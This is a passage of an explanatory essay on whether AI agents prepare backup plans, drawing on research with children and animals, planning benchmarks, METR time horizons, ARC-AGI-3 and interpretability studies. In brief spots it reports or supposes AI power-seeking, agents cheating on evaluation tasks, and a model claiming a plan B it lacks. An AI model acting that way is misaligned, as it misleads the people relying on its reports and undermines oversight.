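These objections do less damage to a prediction about backups than to the one Thorstad mainly attacks, that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity. An agent can want a second courier without wanting anything close to that much power. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) also describes a result by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that is more favourable to backups. Gallow finds that if we assume very little about how designers build an agent, only a few tendencies remain likely, but they include preserving options and leaving less of the future to chance. An agent that tends to preserve options still might not do everything it can to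 protect them.

### Power as plans that survive change

In the philosophy manuscript *Robustness and Resource Control*, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) define a kind of power that fits backup plans better. They keep the agent's goal fixed and ask how well its plans would hold up if circumstances changed. On this view, an assistant with enough money for a taxi is more powerful than one without, provided a taxi could rescue the delivery if the courier failed.

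An agent can make its plans more robust by choosing the order in which it tries them. For a trip to the airport, Levinstein and Rushing suggest trying the train before the taxi, because someone whose train fails can still get a taxi, while someone already in a taxi has given up the train. The traveller then has a backup without buying a second ticket. They also note that buses and taxis both depend on road traffic, whereas a train might depend on track maintenance. An agent has to identify what each plan depends on to find out whether the problem that stopped its first plan would also stop its backup.

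They argue that an agent with a distant goal will generally have reason to seek this kind of power. They allow for exceptions, such as a fragile plan worth trying because it could succeed spectacularly. Some tasks also need little protection because the agent already has what it needs and can foresee each step.

Which plans are robust depends on the agent's goal and abilities. For example, the phone number of a second courier firm is a useful backup only for an assistant that can make calls. Levinstein and Rushing therefore think we can predict that a capable agent will try to put itself in a good position, but not that it will do so by gaining control of resources that people need. Similarly, an observer could be sure that the assistant will prepare a backup without knowing whether it will be a second courier, a scan or a request to borrow someone's car.

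## Backup plans in people and animals, and the inference to machines

Anyone who expects a human-like machine to have a backup plan assumes that humans usually have one. Psychologists have studied how people, including children too young to explain their plans, prepare for more than one outcome. They have given similar tests to apes, monkeys and elephants. They disagree about whether an animal that seems to be preparing for something really is, and people who watch AI systems face the same difficulty.

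### How the forked-tube test works

In 2016 the psychologists Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf introduced a test of whether someone can prepare for two outcomes when only one will happen. It needs almost no language, so they could give it to both two-year-olds and apes. Redshaw, Leamy and colleagues (2018), in *Young children's capacity to imagine and prepare*, ran it like this:

1. The child stands in front of a pipe shaped like an upside-down Y, with one opening at the top and two exits at the bottom, about 25 centimetres apart.
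2. The experimenter drops balls into the top six times while the child only watches. A hidden platform, which the experimenter secretly turns, sends the ball out on the left three times and on the right three times.
3. The experimenter invites the child to catch the ball, without mentioning that two hands might help.
4. The experimenter drops the ball 12 more times. If the child misses it, it rolls away down a ramp.

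A child who covers one exit will catch about half the balls, and covering both makes it possible to catch them all. The ball can't come out of both exits, so one of the two hands is always wasted. A child who uses both anyway seems to have understood that either outcome is possible and prepared for each. Using the second hand is clearly worthwhile under the formula for when to prepare a backup, since one hand fails half the time and adding the other takes almost no effort.

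To cover both exits, the child has to understand that the future could go either way, and making a contingency plan requires the same insight. But covering both exits isn't strictly a contingency plan, because the child does the same thing wherever the ball comes out.

### What children do at different ages

In the 2016 study, most four-year-olds covered both exits with their hands from the first trial and kept doing so. All the two-year-olds and many of the three-year-olds covered only one exit on the first trial. Many of those who later tried covering both went back to covering one.

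Redshaw and colleagues tested whether the youngest children just find it hard to use both hands at once. They gave a second apparatus, made of two separate straight pipes, to 32 children aged about two and a half. The experimenter dropped a ball down each pipe at the same time, so the children needed both hands but didn't have to think about alternatives. Of the 16 children who tried the forked tube first, ten never covered both exits and only two did so every time. When the same children moved on to the straight pipes, 12 of the 16 covered both exits every time.

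The other 16 children started with the straight pipes. All of them then covered both exits of the forked tube at least once, but nine went back to covering one. Redshaw and colleagues think these children probably carried over the habit of using both hands from the straight pipes, without understanding why it helped.

Three-year-olds may understand more than their behaviour suggests. In *Three-year-olds’ ability to plan for mutually exclusive future possibilities*, Turan-Küçük and Kibbe (2024) tested the idea that they know a marble could come out of either of two exits but don't think of covering both. Without help, 25% of three-year-olds and 79% of four-year-olds covered both exits on their first try. Other children first watched videos of two adults playing the game, one covering both exits and the other covering only one. Both adults caught the marble every time, so the children couldn't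 tell from the results which method was better. After watching the videos, 71% of three-year-olds and 83% of four-year-olds covered both exits.

The three-year-olds might just have been copying one of the adults. So Turan-Küçük and Kibbe showed the two methods to a new group of children, then gave them two straight pipes and held a marble over one of them. Of the 24 three-year-olds in this group, 23 covered only the exit below the marble, so they evidently didn't think that two hands were always better.

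A child can also be aware of an alternative and still not prepare for it. Seed and Dickerson, in *Future thinking*, describe an earlier experiment in which a toy mouse could come down either side of a forked slide. Most children aged three to five did not put a mat at the bottom of both sides, although they could say where the mouse would have been if it had gone the other way.

### Apes, elephants and simpler explanations

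The apes in the 2016 study did about as well as the two-year-olds. Redshaw and Suddendorf's *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?* (2024) reports that across that study and two later ones, five of 14 apes and monkeys covered both exits at some point without training, but all five went back to covering one. An animal that understood why covering both exits always works would presumably have kept doing it.

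Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2023), in *Chimpanzees prepare for alternative possible outcomes*, suspected the test was unfair, because holding a palm under each exit doesn't come naturally to chimpanzees. They gave 15 chimpanzees a different task, with a piece of food on each of two tilting platforms. A human competitor dropped a stone down a tube, and if it hit a platform the chimpanzee wasn't holding steady, the food there rolled out of reach. The chimpanzees had already learned how to hold both platforms.

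The chimpanzees held both platforms in 73% of trials when the tube was forked and the stone could hit either one, compared with 49% when the tube was straight and the stone could hit only one. Engelmann and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees may be able to imagine and prepare for alternative outcomes.

Redshaw and Suddendorf were not convinced. In about half of the trials with the straight tube, the chimpanzees guarded a platform that was in no danger, so holding both platforms doesn't require thinking about possibilities. They may have held both more often with the forked tube simply because they wanted each piece of food, without considering that the stone would hit only one platform. The forked tube also had an exit above each piece of food, which might have drawn more attention to both.

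They also didn't accept that the original test was merely too awkward. In another laboratory's experiment, chimpanzees covered two exits in 24.4% of trials when two rewards were certain to fall, but in only 3.4% when one reward could fall from either exit. This suggests that the chimpanzees struggled at least partly with the uncertainty, not only with using both hands.

Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2024) agreed in their reply, *Modal reasoning in non-human animals*, that simpler explanations were possible and that the extra exit could have affected the animals' attention. But they pointed to one of their earlier experiments, in which chimpanzees stopped searching once they had found a reward in the first box, which we would not expect if they simply wanted to open both. They also argued that an ape might realize that a reward could fall on either side but not work out what to do about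 it, as seems to happen with three-year-olds. They proposed that researchers on both sides design the next tests together and agree in advance on what each result would mean.

*Chimpanzees spontaneously prepare for mutually exclusive possibilities* (Warren, Pilgrim and colleagues, 2026) has strengthened the case that chimpanzees make backup plans. In the study, 21 chimpanzees tried to catch food from a U-shaped tube. In their first session of 18 trials, 11 of them covered both ends at least once without any training to do so. Four did so in at least half of the trials, and one did so in all 18. On average, the chimpanzees covered both ends in only 21% of trials, though this rose after they had taken part in trials with a partner.

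The new tube was lower, wider and easier to hold on to than earlier ones, which may be why these chimpanzees did better. Warren and colleagues acknowledge that the chimpanzees may simply have reached for both ends of the tube because food comes out there, without thinking about where the next piece could fall.

In *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* (2025), Hope, Dittakul and colleagues tested 12 elephants with food that could come out of either of two exits. An elephant had to curl its trunk into a scoop to cover both. Eight did so at least once, but only Nammei, a 16-year-old female, did so regularly. She first covered both exits after 205 trials. In her 192 solo trials from then on, she covered both 89 times and got the food 61.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from covering one exit.

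Hope and colleagues think Nammei probably learned by trial and error. She already tended to curl her trunk when covering the left exit, so she only had to put the tip under the right exit for the curl to cover the left one. They also point out that a few extra pieces of apple may not matter much to an animal that can need 250 kilograms of food a day. Some of the other elephants may have understood the problem and not bothered to solve it.

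An agent can therefore look prepared without ever having considered what might go wrong, because it has learned that a certain movement brings a reward. Suppose the office assistant asks the client at one o'clock whether a scan would do. It might be guarding against a missing courier, or it might ask every client this because similar messages earned good ratings in training. An observer could tell which explanation is right as the psychologists did, by removing the uncertainty and seeing whether the preparation stops. If the assistant still asks about a scan when the client is standing at the front desk to collect the contract, it is probably acting out of habit.

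The habit might still save the delivery if the driver doesn't come. But an observer who mistook it for foresight would expect the assistant to prepare for other problems too, such as a wrong address or a missing signature, and might be wrong. Similarly, Nammei's scoop helped her catch apples from that tube but wouldn't have helped her with the tilting platforms.

### How adults prepare

Adults can prepare for several outcomes, but they often don't look far ahead. In *What Human Planning Can Tell Us About Animal Planning*, Martin-Ordas (2020) gave 30 young adults a simple puzzle. A bucket of chocolate lay at the bottom of a narrow container with tough foil over its opening. The participants needed one tool to pierce the foil and another to hook the bucket, and they could take as many as they liked from a set of four.

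When the tools were in the same room as the container, 67% of the adults picked the right two tools before starting. When the tools were in a different room, only 27% did, and 60% set out with a single tool. All 30 got the chocolate in the end. Martin-Ordas suggests that the second group may have accepted a higher risk of error to save mental effort.

Her puzzle tests whether people plan two necessary steps, not whether they plan for failure. Still, it shows how little people may prepare when they can easily go back for what they forgot. Two of the 15 people who had to fetch from the other room took all four tools. She didn't score this as planning, but it was a sensible precaution for someone who wasn't sure which tools would work.

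People also underestimate how badly things can go. In 1994, the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students to predict how long they would take to finish a thesis. On average, the students expected to need 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as it possibly could. They needed about 56. Someone this optimistic will see little reason to prepare a backup. These results don't measure how often people neglect to plan for failure in general, which probably varies a lot by task.

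People are more likely to reach their goals if they decide in advance exactly what they will do and when. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer calls a plan of the form "if X happens, I will do Y" an implementation intention. For example, an office worker might decide that if the envelope is still at the desk at 3:15, she will email a scan. In 2006, Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests of such plans and found a medium-to-large effect, averaging 0.65 standard deviations. An effect of that size would put a typical person with an if-then plan ahead of about 74% of people without one.

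The usual explanation is that noticing the condition triggers the action almost automatically, so the person doesn't have to stop and decide. Many if-then plans specify when to start a task, not what to do if it fails. But asking people to make these plans does make a difference, which suggests that they don't routinely make them on their own.

A backup plan can also make the first plan less likely to succeed. In three experiments reported in *How backup plans can harm goal pursuit* (Shin and Milkman, 2016), people randomly assigned to think through a backup plan before working towards a goal performed worse than the others. The consultancy article *The downside of backup plans* describes the task as unscrambling sentences for a reward such as a free snack.

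Shin and Milkman found that people who had thought through a backup plan wanted the original goal less, and argue that this is why those people performed worse. Pacific Standard's *Could Back-Up Plans Backfire?* quotes their hypothesis that this can happen even if making the backup takes no time or energy away from the first plan.

The effect probably depends on the task. According to the Wisconsin School of Business, the researchers don't expect a backup plan to do harm where luck or innate skill decides the outcome. Shin suggests that people might wait to make a backup plan until they have done everything they can to reach their first goal. It is also unclear how well results from a short word puzzle apply to goals people have cared about for years.

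So if all we know about an agent is that it behaves like a person, we should expect it to be able to suggest an alternative when asked, and to prepare one when the danger is obvious and preparing is easy. But we should also expect that fairly often it will have no backup ready, like a person who sets out with one tool and has to come back for another.

### Four meanings of "human-like"

A machine could resemble people in its inner workings, its behaviour, the character it plays, or the text it learned from. These resemblances support different predictions about backup plans.

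The text that language models learn from includes project plans with a section on risks, advice for travellers who miss a connection, and thrillers in which the hero has a second way out. This is a good reason to expect a model to be able to write a backup plan, but a weaker reason to expect it to make one unprompted. People seldom write about the times they booked a courier without planning for a failed delivery, although this is probably what they usually do. A model could therefore learn to mention backups more often than people prepare them.

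A machine whose inner workings resembled ours might share our reasons for not preparing. It might take only one tool because thinking ahead is tiring, or lose interest in its first goal once it had a second. But language models don't get tired as people do, and we can't assume that thinking about a scan would make the assistant less committed to the courier. Models have other limits, such as how much text they can take into account at once, and these may well produce gaps in their plans, though not necessarily the same gaps as in ours.

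An observer can try to predict a machine without knowing how it works, even if it resembles people only in its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called one way of doing this the intentional stance. The observer treats the machine as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe, given what it has been able to find out, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. The observer then predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants, given those beliefs. Dennett's best-known example is a chess computer, whose opponent can't follow all its calculations but can often predict its move by looking for the best one.

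An observer who takes this stance towards the assistant relies again on the four-premise argument for preparing a backup, so the prediction is only as reliable as the observer's guesses about what the assistant wants and believes.

The philosopher Stephen Stich objected that people are often irrational and that we predict one another partly by expecting mistakes. Nammei illustrates the difficulty. An observer who assumed that she wanted apples and that she knew they could fall on either side would have expected her to cover both exits within a few trials, but she took 205. The observer could explain the delay afterwards by deciding that she didn't want the apples very much, but this would not have helped to predict it.

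The character a model plays supports a more specific prediction. *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of characters because it has to predict what many kinds of people write. Further training then selects and refines one of these characters, the assistant that users are in effect talking to. On this account, we can predict what a model will do by asking what sort of person would behave the way it was trained to. For example, the paper suggests that a model trained to cheat on programming tasks may start to behave badly in other ways because a person who cheats is likely to have other faults.

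This sense of "human-like" probably best supports expecting a backup plan. Developers train assistants to be helpful and careful, and a careful assistant in a novel might well find out which other couriers collect after three. If the persona account is right, a model that has learned to be careful with code might also be careful with couriers, even if nobody trained it to send parcels.

But the character may not explain everything the model does. Developers also train models by rewarding them for completing long tasks, which can teach them habits that don't belong to any character in human writing. The Anthropic researchers leave open how complete their account is and whether it will remain a good guide as developers do more of this training. If a model were rewarded for delivering parcels in a simulated town where couriers always came, it might never learn to prepare for a courier not coming,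 however conscientious its character seemed. It could still write that it had a plan B, because a well-organized assistant would say so, even if it hadn't asked the client about a scan.

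## How planning ability in current models is measured

A model can write that it has a backup plan without having one, so researchers look for other evidence of planning ability. Some give models puzzles and use a program to check the plans they write. Others give agents long or unfamiliar tasks and record how well they do. A few look for plans in the network's internal activity.

### Puzzles with plans that a program can check

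The standard puzzle is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges blocks on a table. The hand can pick up a block from the table or from the top of another block, and can put it down in either kind of place. It can hold only one block at a time, and it can't lift a block that has another one on top.

*Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) includes an example with four blocks. At the start, block 3 is on block 1, block 1 is on block 4, and blocks 4 and 2 are on the table. The goal is to have block 2 on block 4 and block 3 on block 1. This plan works:

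1. Lift block 3 off block 1 and put it down.
2. Lift block 1 off block 4 and put it down.
3. Pick up block 2 and stack it on block 4.
4. Pick up block 3 and stack it on block 1.

Block 3 starts on block 1, as the goal requires, but the hand has to remove it to reach block 4. A solver that never undid anything already in place could not finish.

In the formal version of the puzzle, each action has conditions that must be true before the hand can do it, and a list of the changes it makes. The checking program starts from the first arrangement and goes through the plan in order, applying each action's changes if its conditions are true and rejecting the plan if they aren't. At the end, it checks whether the arrangement meets the goal. A plan that began by lifting block 1 would fail immediately because block 3 is on top of it. A plan that sounds sensible but is impossible to carry out scores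 nothing.

*PlanBench* (2022) turned puzzles like this into a test for language models. GPT-4, the better of the two models in its early results, did poorly on most of the Blocksworld tests, and the researchers called language models "pretty ineffective in reasoning about actions and change".

One of those researchers, Subbarao Kambhampati, became a leading proponent of the view that language models can't plan. On this view, they are sophisticated pattern matchers that produce fluent text but can't reason through a problem with many steps. In a 2024 position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues argued that models could still help by suggesting plans for more reliable programs to check.

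Some of the early failures may have occurred because models misread the problem. *Thinking Forward and Backward* (2024) reports that models often mistook the starting arrangement when given PlanBench's original prompt, so the researchers had the model restate the arrangement in a short form before planning. But the sceptical view was still common in early 2025, when *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) tested twenty models, found that they planned poorly and recommended using dedicated planning programs instead.

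That advice soon looked out of date. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) compared language models with three classical planners, programs that search systematically for a plan. They released the comparison in late 2025 and later added a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The researchers generated 360 new tasks, 45 for each of eight kinds of puzzle, to reduce the risk that the models had seen the answers in training. PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. The new Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some plans for them exceed 1,000 steps. The other puzzles include running an elevator, delivering packages, and Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto marked squares. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, while each classical planner had up to 30 minutes.

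Corrêa and colleagues then disguised the tasks by replacing every name with a random string, so that nothing in the text mentioned blocks or stacking. This doesn't affect a classical planner, because it never uses the meaning of the names. A model that relied on having read about blocks should do much worse on the disguised tasks.

| Solver | Tasks solved out of 360 | With disguised names |
|---|---|---|
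| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 11 more tasks than the best classical planner, and how it compared with classical planners varied widely by puzzle. It solved all 45 tasks in a puzzle about collecting spanners, where the best classical planner solved 38. But it solved only 16 of the 45 tasks about coordinating planetary rovers, where the classical planner LAMA solved 34.

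Every model that had solved any tasks solved fewer when the names were disguised, but the drop was smallest for the newest one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognized a puzzle despite the disguise, for example by noticing that a grid with pushable objects must be Sokoban. It consistently recognized four of the eight puzzles and never recognized the other four. With the names disguised, it solved seven fewer tasks in each group. If its success had depended on recognizing the puzzles, it should have lost more tasks among the four it never recognized.

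A long plan is not always hard to make. GPT-5 wrote a valid elevator plan with 1,729 steps, but an elevator can serve its passengers one at a time in at most four steps each: go to the passenger, let them in, go to their floor, and let them out. For 470 passengers, the largest number in these tasks, that routine would take up to 1,880 steps. Writing a plan this long requires great accuracy, but it may not require working out how one passenger's trip affects the next.

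These results are strong evidence that current models can find alternative plans when given an exact description of their situation. If the robot hand dropped a block, someone could give the model the new arrangement and ask for another plan, which would be another puzzle of the same kind. The results also undermine the general claim that language models can't plan, although the classical planners use far less computing power and are still clearly better at finding the shortest plan.

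But a backup plan has no use in these puzzles, because every action has exactly one result and the model is given all the information at the start. The puzzles also require a plan, so they can't show whether a model would have made one without being asked.

### How to compute a time horizon

A puzzle solver writes its whole plan before anything happens. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tests agents that act and see the results as they go, mostly on software tasks. Its main measure is the time horizon, which expresses the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete in terms of how long they take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to compute it:

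1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to use an expert's estimate instead.
2. The agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it got a good score by cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a task takes people. The time horizon is the point where this chance is 50%.

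Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* adds that the curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of the human time. If t is the time a task takes people and h is the agent's time horizon, we can write such a curve as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β determines how quickly the agent's chances fall as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 1/2 whatever β is. For an agent with a horizon of two hours and a β of 1, the chance of success is 2/3 on a one-hour task and 1/3 on a four-hour task. Its chance doesn't reach 80% until the task is as short as 30 minutes.

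A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, so an agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

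When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the best models had time horizons of around 110 minutes, and the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Growth then sped up, with horizons doubling every four months on METR's chart before its November 2026 update, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that models were quickly gaining abilities relevant to AI research and that these abilities were becoming harder to measure. The new version includes tasks that would take people far longer, because measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the old set, even after METR (2026) enlarged it by 34% in January.

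The growth rate is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's estimates to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were all too long or all too short by the typical difference between one person and another, the horizons would be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

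Doubling the horizon also doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

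The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and a way to score the result automatically, and METR found that agents do worse on messier ones. The November update included some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. An agent with a very long horizon might therefore still misjudge whether a client would mind getting a scan.

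### Why finishing a long task doesn't take a long plan

An agent that can do three days' work may not be able to plan three days ahead. In METR's description of a typical long task, the agent is debugging a complicated system, and each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Nobody could have planned the later repairs at the start, because the problems they fix weren't visible yet.

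The office assistant could spend a whole day on a difficult delivery in the same way. It books a courier, learns that the firm doesn't serve the client's town, finds another, learns that this one requires a customs form, and looks for the form. By evening it may have overcome twenty obstacles without anticipating any of them.

Horizons can also grow just because agents make fewer mistakes. Suppose an agent never plans ahead and can't correct its errors, but gets each step right 99% of the time. It has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row. If its error rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, it has an even chance of completing 138. Its horizon in steps has doubled, even though it still doesn't plan ahead.

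Real agents correct errors, so long tasks reveal more about replanning than about preparation. An agent that often completes tasks like METR's debugging example must be good at working out what to do next when something goes wrong. Because it can improvise well, at least on software tasks, it has less reason to prepare a backup.

If an agent made a detailed plan with several branches and then completed the task, METR's scores would not show the plan. Someone would have to read the record of the run to find it.

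### Games without instructions

Software tasks resemble work that models have seen many times in training. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tries to avoid this by using unfamiliar games. It tests planning, memory and exploration by putting an agent in an interactive environment without stating any rules or goal (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The agent has to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning. At launch, people could solve all the environments, while leading models scored under 1%.

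By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had two very different scores, depending on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The model scored 99.9% with a "provider adapter", a harness adapted for OpenAI's models. The run with the Standard harness used the maximum reasoning effort, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article, so the lower score wasn't due to a lack of computation.

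In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported. It too needed the adapter.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect September result to the software around the model. The harness clearly matters, but so does the model, because Astra scored 62.7% without the adapter on a test that every leading model had failed six months earlier. The same model can be much better or worse at dealing with the unfamiliar depending on the software around it, so anyone trying to predict an agent needs to consider both.

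Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, quotes ARC Prize's finding that the model's notes included a compact symbolic description of each environment. In one game, the model recorded the level, the direction a hub was facing and the lengths of several mechanisms, and worked out which control did what. An agent with a description like this can work out the result of a move before making it. Marcus, a longtime advocate of building such descriptions into AI systems, was impressed but thought the key question was how robust the ability is. He expected the model to have trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

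An agent in one of these games has to act partly in order to learn, as the assistant does when it checks the front desk at 3:15. So ARC-AGI-3 tests an important part of planning under uncertainty that Blocksworld leaves out. But a high score doesn't show whether the agent had a second approach ready or thought of one only after the first failed. An observer might be able to tell from the agent's notes, if it wrote the second approach down.

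A model may not need to write out a backup plan in order to make one. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the model on short tasks that it had to answer without writing out its reasoning. Astra's 50% time horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes, though this estimate is rough because the model solved nearly all of the available tasks. A person needs only a few seconds to think of sending a scan instead of using a courier. A model like this could easily do the same without leaving any trace in its written reasoning, so some researchers look for plans inside the network.

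### A model that chose its rhyme in advance

The clearest example of planning in a language model comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A language model produces one word at a time, so it could have started the second line without planning its ending and chosen a rhyme only at the last word.

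The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of activity in the network that tend to occur with a particular concept. They found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The sound at the end of "grab it" had activated features for rhymes, and these had activated the two candidate words.

To find out whether these features affected what the model wrote, the researchers changed their strength and let the model continue:

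- When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit".
- When they added a feature for "green" to another poem, the second line changed from "Illuminating the peaceful night" to "Upon the meadow's verdant green", even though "green" doesn't rhyme with the first line's "light".
- When they added "rabbit" or "green" to 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended the line with the added word in 70% of cases.

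In the carrot poem, changing the features had an effect only when done at the line break. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" in the middle of the line. So the model had picked an ending and was choosing earlier words that would lead to it.

The two candidate words look like a plan and a backup, since the model used "habit" when it couldn't use "rabbit". But a contingency plan also needs a condition for switching to the alternative, and there is no evidence that the model had one. "Habit" may just have been its second choice, just as someone choosing a restaurant can have a second favourite without having decided what to do if the first is full. The researchers also suppressed "rabbit" before the model started the line. A better test would suppress it after the model had written as far as "a starving", and check whether the model had kept a second ending that still fitted.

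It isn't clear how often models plan like this. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or their method misses some of its plans. The method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successful cases.

The plan also covers only a single line of verse. One of the researchers pointed out in a discussion of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that even ordinary sentences require a little planning of this kind. To answer "An astronomer" when someone asks what we call a person who studies the stars, a model has to represent that the next word starts with a vowel before it produces "An" rather than "A". This is far from the planning needed to ask a client at one o'clock about something that might go wrong at three.

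### Look-ahead in chess and Sokoban

Networks that play games can look further ahead. A conventional chess program is built to search through possible moves and replies. Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, also searches this way, but its neural network can suggest a move from the current position alone. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether this network just recognizes promising moves or works out what will happen next.

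"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" used difficult puzzles with a single best line of play and found three kinds of evidence for look-ahead. First, altering the network's activity on the squares where future moves would end had an unusually large effect on the move it suggested. Second, some parts of the network passed information between the squares of later moves and the squares of earlier ones. Third, a simple program that read the network's internal activity could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

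Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended this work and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, although this varies greatly between positions. Cruz also found evidence that the network considers several possible lines of play. This is closer to contingency planning than the rhymes are, because in chess the alternatives depend on what the opponent does. But the network suggests only one move at a time and calculates again after the opponent replies, so it doesn't have to keep any of the alternatives.

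A network can also look ahead correctly and then not act on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on "forgotten" puzzles, where the network seems to find the right move partway through its calculation but then suggests a different one. The researchers concluded that the network's learned preferences for moves that are usually good can override its look-ahead. Someone who found the winning line inside the network would then wrongly predict that the network was about to play it. The same could happen with an assistant that works out that it should ask about a scan but has learned from most of its training that booking the courier is enough.

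Sokoban makes planning especially important because the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner stays there. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without anyone programming it to plan. They found that it stores future moves as activity in particular parts of its memory. In these parts, high activity at a square means a box on that square will go in a certain direction. The network builds routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the target squares, and marks obstacles with negative values.

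*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024) showed that an observer could use the network's plan to predict its actions about 50 steps in advance, and that the plan helped cause those actions. This is much better evidence of planning than a solved puzzle, because the plan exists before the network makes its moves. But the network plays only one game, in which nothing happens by chance, so it had no reason to learn to keep a backup plan.

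At the start of a level, the network often moves around in circles before it touches a box, and its plan gets longer and better over these first few steps. Training rewards this behaviour because the extra steps let the network do more computation before it makes a push that it can't undo. Someone who watched only the moves might mistake this planning for aimless wandering.

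## Whether current models prepare for failure and recover from it

An assistant can respond well to a missing courier at 3:15 without having prepared for that risk at one o'clock. Researchers often test this kind of recovery by breaking a tool that an agent is using and recording what the agent does next. They rarely test preparation, and most recovery tests can't show it because the agent can still use the alternative after the failure. Even a sensible agent would lose little by waiting, so it would have little reason to prepare.

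### Finding another way after a clear error message

Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Hell or High Water*, tested whether models find another way to answer a question when a tool stops working. They took questions people had written about databases and turned the matching database queries into 4,450 small programs, called functions. The model searches for functions by description and writes code to run them. Each of the test's 830 questions has at least two solutions that share no functions. One uses a single function, and another chains two or more.

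The test software disables the first function the agent tries, then returns a message that the function is unavailable and the agent should try a different one. GPT-4o answered 60.5% of the questions correctly when everything worked, but 38.4% when its first choice failed. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of the five models, fell from 71.4% to 41.1%.

The paper calls the second solution a backup plan, but an agent that found it only after the first one failed was replanning. Nobody checked whether the agents had thought of it earlier.

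Most failures came from searching. In 53% to 66% of each model's failed runs, the right function never appeared in the search results. Wang and colleagues also tested models without search by listing the functions in the prompt. When the prompt listed only the three functions that the question needed, disabling one barely affected Qwen 2.5. So this model could switch to an alternative listed in its prompt, but had trouble finding one among thousands.

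Another version removed every function that could answer the question, so the best response was to give up. Llama 3.3 often stopped before it had used all its turns, while Qwen 2.5 generally kept trying. Qwen's persistence didn't help much in the main test, where the two models were equally accurate without failures and Qwen was slightly less accurate with them. Someone watching Qwen keep trying might still have thought it had plenty of backups.

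These models are old now, and the researchers ran only preliminary tests on models that reason at length before acting, so the results are most useful as a baseline.

### Failures with and without an error message

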